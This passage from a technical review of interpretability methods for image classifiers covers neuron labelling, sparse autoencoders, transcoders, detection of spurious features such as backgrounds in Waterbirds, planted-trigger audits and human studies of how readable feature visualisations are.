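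LINE scored higher than CLIP-Dissect and two other methods on a benchmark that, like LINE, tests labels with generated images. This comparison favours LINE because LINE and the benchmark used the same image generator. LINE's scores fell when the researchers gave it a different generator, but it still scored highest. It also had the best overall result in a test on real photographs.

An image generator may add a web when asked for a spider, so a strong response to generated spiders doesn't prove that the neuron responds to the animal. LINE therefore also used an image-editing model to remove only the named object from photographs. The activations of the neurons labeled "volcano" and "steam train" fell nearly to zero when those objects were removed. This is much better evidence that the label describes what activates the neuron, but it comes from selected examples. In other cases the editing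 model failed to remove the object or introduced artifacts, which makes it hard to tell a wrong label from a bad edit.

The starting names can also limit what LINE finds. On neurons that Singla and Feizi had labelled as spurious, it missed graduation clothing, apparently because none of the starting names was related to it. For a polysemantic neuron, LINE may find one trigger and miss the others.

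### Verifying a label before accepting it

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that methods shouldn't assume every neuron has a clear function. Their method first selects neurons whose strongest responses stand out, by comparing the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations with the median. It then crops each selected neuron's top 20 images to the active region, groups similar crops and uses CLIP to suggest two labels for each group, so a polysemantic neuron can receive several labels.

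The program then tests each label by generating images from it and calculating the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the neuron more than 99% of the real images do. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the labels from CLIP were "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, so the program kept only the second label.

On a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for this method and 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Much of the difference comes from the method's verification step, which discards labels with below-average rates before averaging the rest. Without that step the rate was 73%, which is a fairer comparison with 58%, although leaving out neurons with no clear preference still raises it.

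Verification also depends on what the generator can generate well. With a network trained on satellite images, the generated images looked quite different from real ones, and the average rate fell to 75%. In that setting, a correct label could fail the test only because the generator depicted the concept poorly.

Neurons without a verified label also matter in an audit, because they can still have a large weight to a class. Ranking them by their contribution to that class would show which ones a person should inspect first.

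## Sparse features in vision transformers and what happens when they are removed

Labelling or removing a unit works best if the unit responds mainly to one thing. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars would need two labels, and removing it to correct an error about cars could also make the network worse at recognizing cats. Polysemantic units like this one led researchers to use sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a layer's activations into features that each respond to one thing.

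### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a feature is a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a cat produces the pattern (1, 1, 0) while a car produces (1, 0, 1). The first neuron responds to both, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. All three activations together identify the object, since (3, 3, 0) is three times the cat pattern and (3, 0, 3) is three times the car pattern. A layer can represent more patterns than it has neurons, as long as only a few occur at once.

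A sparse autoencoder looks for these patterns without labels. Its encoder turns the layer's activations x into a much longer list z of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W_dec is the pattern of one feature. Training minimises

average of (x̂ − x)² + λ × average of |z|

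The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most features to zero. An analyst then interprets a feature the same way as a neuron, by looking at the images or parts of images that activate it most.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied this to a ConvNeXt trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The network's last feature stage has 768 channels at each of 49 positions, so each photograph produces 49 lists of 768 activations. The autoencoder re-expressed each list using a dictionary of 8,192 features and preserved 99.8% of the variance. Some features responded mainly to landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight features that Sharma studied closely responded to only one thing; a landing-gear feature, for example, also responded to engines.

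Other studies found features that are easier to interpret than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. *SALVE* (2025) found features specific to one class in both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In its transformer examples, the heat maps of the features for "church" and "English springer" covered the building and the dog.

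### Removing a feature from the aircraft classifier

Top-activating images show what a feature responds to, but not whether the classifier uses it. Ablation tests that use directly. Sharma compared two kinds of ablation on the 50 image patches that most activated each of the eight features. One blurred part of the photograph, and the other set the feature to zero inside the network.

Blurring the patch and its immediate surroundings changed the predicted class in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same size. Setting the feature to zero at all 49 positions changed no predictions and lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.098 on average, while the blur lowered it by 4.5.

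The classifier therefore relies on these regions, but not much on any single feature. Blurring the landing gear also disrupts the features for wheels, shadows and the underside of the aircraft, while removing one feature leaves the others in place. An analyst who tested only single features might wrongly conclude that the landing gear was irrelevant.

Sharma also removed each feature only at the position where it was most active, which lowered the logit by 0.007. This is weak evidence about the feature's importance, because the network averages the 49 positions before classifying the image.

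An autoencoder adds a further complication because its copy of the activations is imperfect. If x is the penultimate layer and e = x − x̂ is the part that the copy misses, the logit of class k is

logit_k = Σ_f z_f × (w_k · d_f) + w_k · (b_dec + e) + b_k

Here d_f is the pattern of feature f, and w_k is the list of weights from the layer to the class. Each feature has a contribution, as a neuron does, but e can also affect the score. Replacing x with x̂ removes e, which can change the prediction even if no feature is removed. Sharma therefore measured each effect against a run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the activations with all features left in. As a second control, removing a random feature had almost no effect.

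### Connections between features in a vision transformer

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers. In every layer, attention exchanges information between patches, and then a small network called an MLP processes each patch separately. Both add their results to the numbers already in the patch's list. Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one layer at a time and so doesn't show how features in different layers affect each other. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. It learns to predict what each MLP will output from what goes into it. The features found in one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

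z^l = φ(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{m ≤ l} W_dec^{m→l} z^m

Here x^l is the input to the MLP in layer l, ŷ^l is its predicted output, and φ sets weak activations to zero. Since each feature has one pattern that it reads and others that it writes into later layers, the connection from feature s to a later feature t can be calculated from the transcoder's weights alone:

w_st = (sum of what s writes into the layers between s and t) · (what t reads)

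A large weight between two features means little if they are almost never active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply the weight by the share of cases in which both are active. If w_st is 5 but the features are active together only 2% of the time, the adjusted weight is 0.1. A weight of 0.2 between features that are active together half the time gives the same adjusted weight.

A test of the adjusted weights took the ten most strongly connected features for each of 50 ImageNet classes and replaced their activations with average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when the features were chosen by unadjusted weights, and to 50% when they were chosen by how often they fired together. The adjusted weights therefore identify features that CLIP's accuracy depends on. Removing random features raised accuracy to 66%, so a change of a few points in such a test may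 mean very little.

### A rule for flagging spurious features

Chen and colleagues use the connections to look for spurious features automatically. For a given class, they find the feature that most influences the class's logit. They then compare how strongly earlier features connect to it with how often those features fire on the same images of the class. The images come from ImageNet and two other collections.

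| | Often fire together | Rarely fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong connection | "Causal" | "Spurious" |
| Weak connection | "Non-discriminative" | Not named |

The rule is based on the idea that a network shouldn't depend strongly on something usually absent from images of the object. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", two cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found in other networks.

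This is encouraging because the rule recovered known cues in a different kind of network. But only two classes are shown, so the results don't indicate how many of the rule's other flags would be wrong or how many known cues it would miss. A person also still has to look at the images to find out that a flagged feature responds to graffiti.

A more serious problem is that some of the strongest spurious cues almost always appear with the object. For example, most photographs of a car wheel show the rest of the car, so a feature for the car body would fire together with the wheel feature. If the connection were strong, the rule would classify the car-body feature as "causal". Feeders are easier to detect because most photographs of hummingbirds don't contain one. Adding images from other collections helps only if the cue is less common there.

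Conversely, the rule can classify a feature as spurious even though it responds to part of the object. An open door is part of a freight car but is visible in few photographs, so a door feature with a strong connection would look spurious. How often two features fire together doesn't show whether one of them responds to part of the object.

### Removing background features on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a standard test with a known spurious cue, the background. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. At test time the background is unrelated to the bird, so a classifier that relies on it will do badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

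Chen and colleagues fitted a last layer to CLIP to tell the two kinds of bird apart. They made one list of the transcoder features that were important for training images with a water background and another for images with a land background. They reasoned that features on both lists should describe birds, while features on only one list should describe the background. They replaced the background features with average values.

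The table gives the accuracy for two of the four groups. SpLiCE describes CLIP's final representation as a mixture of named concepts. A person then removes the concepts related to land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". BatchTopK is a variant of the sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random features removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
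| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The transcoder raised accuracy for waterbirds on land by 23 percentage points, more than any other method, and lowered accuracy for landbirds on land by 3 points. It probably removed some of the network's dependence on land, but part of the change could come from a general shift towards answering "waterbird", which would raise accuracy on waterbirds and lower it on landbirds. Removing random features seems to have caused a general shift towards "landbird". Results for landbirds on water would help distinguish the two explanations, since a general shift towards "waterbird" would lower accuracy on that group.

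The two lists may also not separate birds from backgrounds as cleanly as intended. Because 95% of the training birds are on their usual background, sorting the images by background nearly sorts them by bird as well. A feature for webbed feet might appear only on the water list, and the method would remove it. The method also needs images sorted by background, so someone must already know that the background is the problem.

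### Finding a bias from how errors would be corrected

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using the classifier's own errors, and needs only images with correct class labels. The method cuts the images that the network assigns to a class into patches and splits the patches' activations into ten concepts. A patch can contain some of a concept, such as "waves", or none of it, but never a negative amount.

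The idea is that a missed waterbird still has a waterbird's body, so what the network lacks is more likely to be the water. A landbird wrongly labelled "waterbird" doesn't have that body, so something else, probably water, must have triggered the label. To see what the network would need, the program changes the activations a in the direction that reduces the error:

a′ = a − d × (gradient of the error with respect to a)

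It leaves the network's weights alone. For each concept, it records how much more often the concept is active after the step on missed images of the class (E_missed), and how much less often on images wrongly assigned to the class (E_false). The bias score is the average of the two:

score = (E_missed + E_false) / 2

In a hypothetical example, a water concept is active in 20% of missed waterbirds before the step and 90% after it. On landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, it falls from 85% to 25%. The two changes, 0.70 and 0.60, average to a score of 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts reliably came from the background, mostly dense vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds.

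They then subtracted the flagged concepts from the activations of new images, without retraining the network. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group it did worst on, averaged over ten runs. Colored MNIST is a handwritten digit recognition task in which the digits' colour is the misleading cue.

| Test | No change | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
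| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA (blond or not blond) | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

Overall accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%, so a shift towards one answer is unlikely to explain the improvement. The worst-group figure takes all four combinations of bird and background into account, which makes it stronger evidence than the result from two groups. However, the two studies used different networks, so their accuracies aren't comparable.

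The CelebA result is less certain. Results from removing random concepts varied by about 18 points, more than the gain from removing the flagged ones. Some of the flagged concepts responded to lips, eye make-up, or hair shape and length, which carry partial information about gender. One flagged concept for "blond" showed blond hair. Vitry and colleagues suspect it responds to the hair's length, but if it responds to the colour, the method has flagged a core feature.

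On Colored MNIST, removing the flagged concepts harmed the classifier's performance, though less than removing random ones. Vitry and colleagues think digit colour and shape share the same directions in the network, so removing one also removes part of the other. Removing a correctly identified cue can therefore still make the classifier worse.

The method also assumes that core features are present in the images the classifier gets wrong. If a waterbird is small or partly hidden, the step may also add the concept for its body. A classifier that makes few errors leaves the method few images to use. Methods that retrain on images with known groups do much better, with 87–93% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 81–89% in CelebA, but they need group labels that developers often don't have. The Waterbirds figures also come from a larger network.

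### Neurons or sparse features

These methods all assume that combinations of neurons are easier to understand than single neurons. Several studies from 2026 question whether this is true of the combinations that sparse autoencoders find.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested three types of autoencoder on three vision models and three image collections. They divided each image into 16 patches, and a captioning model described each patch. A language model read the descriptions along with a feature's activations and guessed what the feature responds to. It then used that guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect.

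All 27 autoencoders preserved at least about 89% of the variance in the activations, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, so an autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately without having interpretable features. Other common measures of interpretability didn't agree with this score, and most didn't agree with each other as expected. Some features are still useful, because most of the 16 participants in a survey correctly identified features for branches and water, which would be spurious for most classes of birds.

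A low score may also reflect a poor caption, since a feature for a subtle texture is hard to describe. The scores are for autoencoder features, so they aren't evidence that neurons would score higher.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which key parts stayed at or near random values. The main tests used language models. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour using features. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's real features. The restricted versions were still partly trained, though, and the one that did best on interpretability could adjust its patterns slightly.

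They also made artificial data from 3,200 known patterns. When some patterns were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the patterns while explaining 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered patterns were the most common ones. If the same happens in image models, an autoencoder may miss rare triggers like the baseball that activates a shark detector.

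The case for inspecting single neurons has become stronger, though mostly in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay that most neurons are readable after all. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical companion paper to follow.

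Better tools explain part of the change. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models.

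Cammarata's argument also draws on the image classifier InceptionV1. He now thinks that its cat-and-car unit detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces, flames and pool tables, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had rejected the idea that the unit responds to a visual cue shared by cats and cars. Both readings could be partly right if the unit began as a shape detector and acquired more specific triggers during training, which is close to what Cammarata proposes.

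Under the new reading, a car front would be a spurious cue for "cat" because the two look alike, not because the neuron has an unrelated second trigger. Other pointed objects should then raise the score too. But a neuron that responds mainly to one feature could still cause errors through a weaker response to another. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and doubts that partly explaining a neuron can guarantee that it is fully understood.

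Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts lie along curves and surfaces rather than single directions. They found this in language models for values such as temperatures, colours and days of the week. An autoencoder often covers such a curve or surface with many features that each respond to a small part of it, and changing one of these features can push the activations off the surface instead of moving them along it. If vision models represent water in this way, from ripples to open sea, removing one water feature would leave most of the cue in place. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features instead, based on how often features fire together or exclude each other.

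## Tests of whether unit inspection can be trusted

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew beforehand which cues the classifier had learned, so nobody could count how many an inspection missed. To measure missed cues, researchers plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the network has learned it, and check whether an explanation reveals it.

### Cues the user doesn't suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations of a network's predictions would alert an engineer to a spurious feature she didn't know about. In their hypothetical example, she receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

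Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each training set, they added a cue to the images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if its label changed to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

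The tests covered three families of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Concept activation measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept the user has named. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the user already suspected the right cue, these methods could often confirm it. On hand X-rays with a tag, the attribution maps scored 0.65–0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46–0.61, so attribution also produced false alarms. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms. Both methods detected the blur poorly.

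Detection is harder when an engineer has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this case by comparing the explanations of normal and cue-reliant networks on such images. With concept activation, the rankings of the other concepts didn't differ significantly between the networks, so they gave no sign of a hidden cue. The attribution maps did differ. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.35–0.39 for three of the four attribution methods. But an engineer usually has just one network and can't make this comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

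The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about spurious cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
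| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Every explanation made people more cautious, but only those who had been warned and saw concept activations rejected the classifier. Training-point ranking also lowered the rating of a normal classifier to 3, so it seems to have made people more doubtful in general. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue, and argues that some may.

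Adebayo and colleagues did not test unit inspection. Of the methods they tested, attribution maps are the most similar, but they are meant to show which pixels influenced the prediction, while a neuron's heat map shows where that neuron is active. Unit inspection has an advantage when the cue is unknown, because the inspector does not have to name it first. If many training images of a class contain a tag, a neuron that responds to tags may rank high for that class, and its top-activating images would show the tag. The inspector still needs images that contain the cue or a visualisation that reproduces it, and could easily overlook a blurred background in either.

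### Hidden triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* describes a planted-cue test that included feature visualisation. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that each of 12 triggers made it predict an unrelated class. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur. The other four were everyday objects. For example, training photographs that contained a fork were labelled "cicada".

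The object triggers are the most similar to ordinary spurious features. The researchers planted each one by relabelling about 1 in 1,500 training images. The objects produced the intended label in 31–43% of test images, compared with 92–98% for the patches.

The researchers looked for the triggers inside the network by doubling the activation of each penultimate-layer neuron in turn. For each target class, they visualised the ten neurons that raised its score most on average over validation images. They also visualised the class score directly. Choosing neurons by their average effect may have made the triggers harder to find, since a neuron for forks contributes little on average if few of the images contain a fork.

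In the test, 100 people saw ten pictures from each method and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Of the seven existing methods that generate images, the most helpful generated patches designed to mislead the network, and it did better than feature visualisation. The study also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

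*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which entrants could use any method to find four secret object triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. Another, which used a form of feature visualisation, found three but misidentified the potted plant as a Christmas tree.

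That entry's developers noticed that maximising a class score tended to bring out the strongest features of the class and hide subtler ones, such as triggers. Spurious features could be hidden in the same way. A visualisation of "hummingbird", for example, might show feathers and beaks but not the feeder. Visualising neurons or components separately, as the surveys did, should reduce this problem.

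Both entries that found every trigger compared the altered network with a clean one. An auditor can't do this when the cue comes from the training data, because no clean network exists. Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find patch and object triggers, but that style triggers remain hard to find. A style, like the blurred background, has no outline or location of its own.

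### Cues that a network detects but doesn't use

Inspection can also flag a cue that has no influence on the prediction. Many audits use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a layer's activations whether an image contains a certain concept. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses this information, as with the printed words in CLIP's final layer.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, point out a further problem with probes. If most melanomas in the audit images happen to have a ruler next to them, the network's response to melanoma is enough to predict the ruler. The probe will then succeed even if the network has never learned to detect rulers. Their method, ICON, considers all the concepts together:

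1. The auditor labels a set of images with every concept that might matter, along with the correct class.
2. A technique called partial least squares finds the mixture of concepts and the mixture of activations that vary together most closely. It removes this pair of mixtures and looks for the next.
3. For each pair, the program divides the explained variance among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the mixture. Each concept gets only what the earlier ones left unexplained.
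4. The program adds up each concept's shares for the layer:

(sum of the shares of all concepts and the class) + unexplained share = 1

Suppose the label "melanoma" alone would explain 60% of a layer's variance, the ruler alone 30%, and both together 62%. If the label has the larger weight, it is credited with 60% and the ruler with 2%, leaving 38% unexplained. A probe would probably make the ruler look much more important.

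Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images with 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the networks. In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard statistical method was slightly more accurate than ICON.

Another test of ICON used photographs of skin lesions with a planted cue, the view through a microscope lens. Each network was trained on a version of the data in which between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images had this cue. As the networks came to rely on the lens, ICON's score for it rose from about 0% to 43% of the total assigned to the listed concepts and classes. For the network that had never seen the lens in training, ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma were strongly correlated in the audit images. The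 linear probe's score rose to as much as 12%.

The early layers of both kinds of network carried information about the lens, but only the networks that relied on it kept that information through to the output. An early unit that responds to a cue is therefore weak evidence that the classifier depends on that cue. Ablation or an edited image would be a better test.

A real application also supports the method. A network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. The probe suggested that the network used sex and several health-related concepts, while ICON suggested that it used mainly sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

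How ICON divides the variance reduces false alarms, but it could hide a real cue that almost always accompanies the class, because ICON may attribute the variance they share to the class label. The audit images therefore need to include enough cases where either the cue or the class appears without the other. ICON also can't identify a cue that the auditor hasn't listed. Unexplained variance is only a sign that something may be missing from the list, or that the network represents a listed concept in a way a linear method can't capture. Unit inspection could help here by suggesting concepts to add to the list.

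### How well people can read a unit

People who inspect a unit's pictures can also misread them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from such pictures. They showed participants reference pictures for a unit of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. One photograph activated it strongly and the other very weakly.

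Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when they had feature visualisations as references. With natural photographs that activated the unit, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered several seconds faster. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that earlier researchers had picked as especially readable weren't significantly easier.

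In a second experiment, accuracy was 73% with a single natural photograph and about 65% with a single visualisation. Adding more pictures helped, and so did adding pictures that activated the unit least. With nine of each, accuracy reached 91% for natural photographs and 72% for visualisations.

This is good evidence that both kinds of picture carry information about a unit. But for spurious features, it matters most whether people can tell an object from the things that appear with it, and the task doesn't test this. Someone who mistakes a water neuron for an otter neuron would still choose a photograph of an otter in water over one of a desk. Natural photographs also have an advantage when the new pictures are natural photographs too. Borowski and colleagues accept this advantage because the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural images.

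Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can tell what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a single-colour square hiding a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

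Participants were right 67% of the time with feature visualisations and 66–67% with other references, such as natural photographs or a mix of photographs and visualisations. Without any references, they were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

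These results count against the claim that feature visualisation is better than photographs at separating causes from things that merely accompany them. The test was hard, though, because the squares had a fixed size and, for some photographs, the two copies activated the unit almost equally. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. Participants also didn't see a heat map of the photograph in question, the aid that Singla and Feizi's crowd workers relied on most. The study is therefore better evidence about the limits of visualisations than about the whole procedure used in the surveys.

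Larger networks could be easier to interpret, since they have more units to spread their features over. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the choice between two photographs to compare 767 units from nine networks, which had between 7 and 89 million parameters. Two of the networks were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million images from ImageNet.

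People were right about 80% of the time for every network when they had natural photographs as references. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Adversarial training made feature visualisations considerably more helpful, which supports the surveys' use of robust models, but natural photographs helped more even for the robust network.

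### What the strongest response can't tell

Even a perfect visualisation would leave much of a unit's behaviour unknown, though better visualisations might help people. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Don't trust your eyes* by treating a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation finds the image with the highest activation, f_max, and a second visualisation can find the image with the lowest, f_min. Someone who knows only these two images and their activations must then predict f(x) for a new image.

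One could guess the midpoint between f_max and f_min every time. This guess is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit f and any method of prediction, there is another possible unit f′ with the same two images and activations, for which

largest prediction error ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

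Suppose that unit A reaches an activation of 1 on one picture of water and has low activations on everything else. Unit B is the same except that it reaches 0.9 on a baseball. Their highest and lowest points are identical, so perfect visualisations of the two units would also be identical and could not show which one responds to baseballs.

The result also holds for networks trained in the usual way and for much simpler functions, such as convex ones. It isn't even possible to guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions are constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input, neither of which resembles a unit in an image classifier.

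There is also a partial exception for functions that are known to change slowly. If the activation can fall by at most L per unit of distance between two images, then

f(x) ≥ f_max − L × (distance from x to the visualisation)

When L is small enough, this determines whether f(x) is closer to the maximum. Adversarial training tends to reduce L, but only for tiny changes to an image, so it is unlikely to provide a useful guarantee for a different photograph.

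These theorems rule out guarantees, but inspecting units can still lead to useful guesses. The theorems don't establish how often real networks contain a unit like B, and people asked to choose between two photographs did much better than chance. They also assume that the inspector has only the two extremes. Top-activating photographs, several different visualisations and tests on new images all add information, though none of them provides a guarantee for every possible image.

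Geirhos and colleagues also tested feature visualisation on an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated a visualisation of each class and compared its activations with those of photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of a class were about as dissimilar to that class's visualisation as to photographs of other classes, and the similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

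This conclusion is probably too broad for spurious features, because the surveys examined neurons in the penultimate layer, where the similarity was higher. A visualisation could also show the right object or cue even if its edges and textures differ from those in photographs. But the test gives a good reason not to treat a visualisation as a typical input.

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its predictions stay almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining it with dataset images. Neuhaus and colleagues did much the same when they confirmed candidate cues on photographs showing only the cue. That check guards against cues that a visualisation wrongly suggests, but it can't find cues that no visualisation shows.

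### Units that respond to something missing

Some neurons are hard to interpret because their activation depends on what isn't in the image. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation.

A neuron's top-activating images may not show everything that affects its activation. Suppose a neuron takes input from two earlier neurons, one that responds to an Irish setter's features and one that responds to a spaniel's snout. Its activation is the setter response minus twice the spaniel response, with negative results set to zero. A setter response of 3 alone gives an activation of 3. If a spaniel's snout with a response of 1 also appears, the activation falls to 1. The top-activating images would show setters, but they would not reveal that spaniel snouts lower the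 activation.

To test for this in ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They then pasted a small patch from the image regions that least activated the unit into a random corner of each image. In a ResNet-50, the average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03 with these patches and to 0.16 with random ones. In a VGG-19, it fell from 2.98 to 0.94 with these patches and to 2.68 with random ones. Since random patches had little effect, the drop isn't just a result of covering part of the image.

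In the ResNet-50 examples studied, units that responded to one class were often suppressed by features of a similar class. One unit responded to border collies and was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This is a sensible way to separate similar breeds and isn't necessarily a fault.

Treating the absence of a feature as evidence becomes a fault when that feature is a spurious cue. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on images of skin lesions in which every benign image had a colourful patch and no malignant image did. They then applied a common correction that penalises the network during training if the patch influences the score for "benign". The network could still treat the lack of a patch as evidence for "malignant", so they added a penalty for that too.

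| Training | Accuracy on images without patches | Accuracy on malignant images with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 0% |
| Penalty for using the patch's presence | 77% | 17% |
| Penalty for using its presence or absence | 81% | 43% |

A network trained without the cue also reached 81% on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their correction removed the bias. The last column suggests that the correction removed only part of it. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, so adding a patch still cut that rate by about half.

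To find features that suppress a unit, inspectors can also look at the images that activate it least, or at a visualisation that minimises its activation. This requires the values from before the network sets negative results to zero, because afterwards a suppressed unit looks the same as one that has nothing to respond to. Hesse and colleagues also calculate what influences a class's score on images of other classes. For example, an image of a benign lesion with a plaster can show that plasters lower the score for "malignant", which an image of a malignant lesion without a plaster can't.

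A logical description of a unit can include NOT without proving that the concept after it suppresses the unit. In Mu and Andreas's formulas, NOT means that the unit's active regions don't overlap with the concept. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that followed NOT, activations fell no further than with random patches. Such a formula therefore needs to be tested by changing the image, as in the swimming hole example, where turning the water blue changed the prediction.

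### Cues that appear at middling activation

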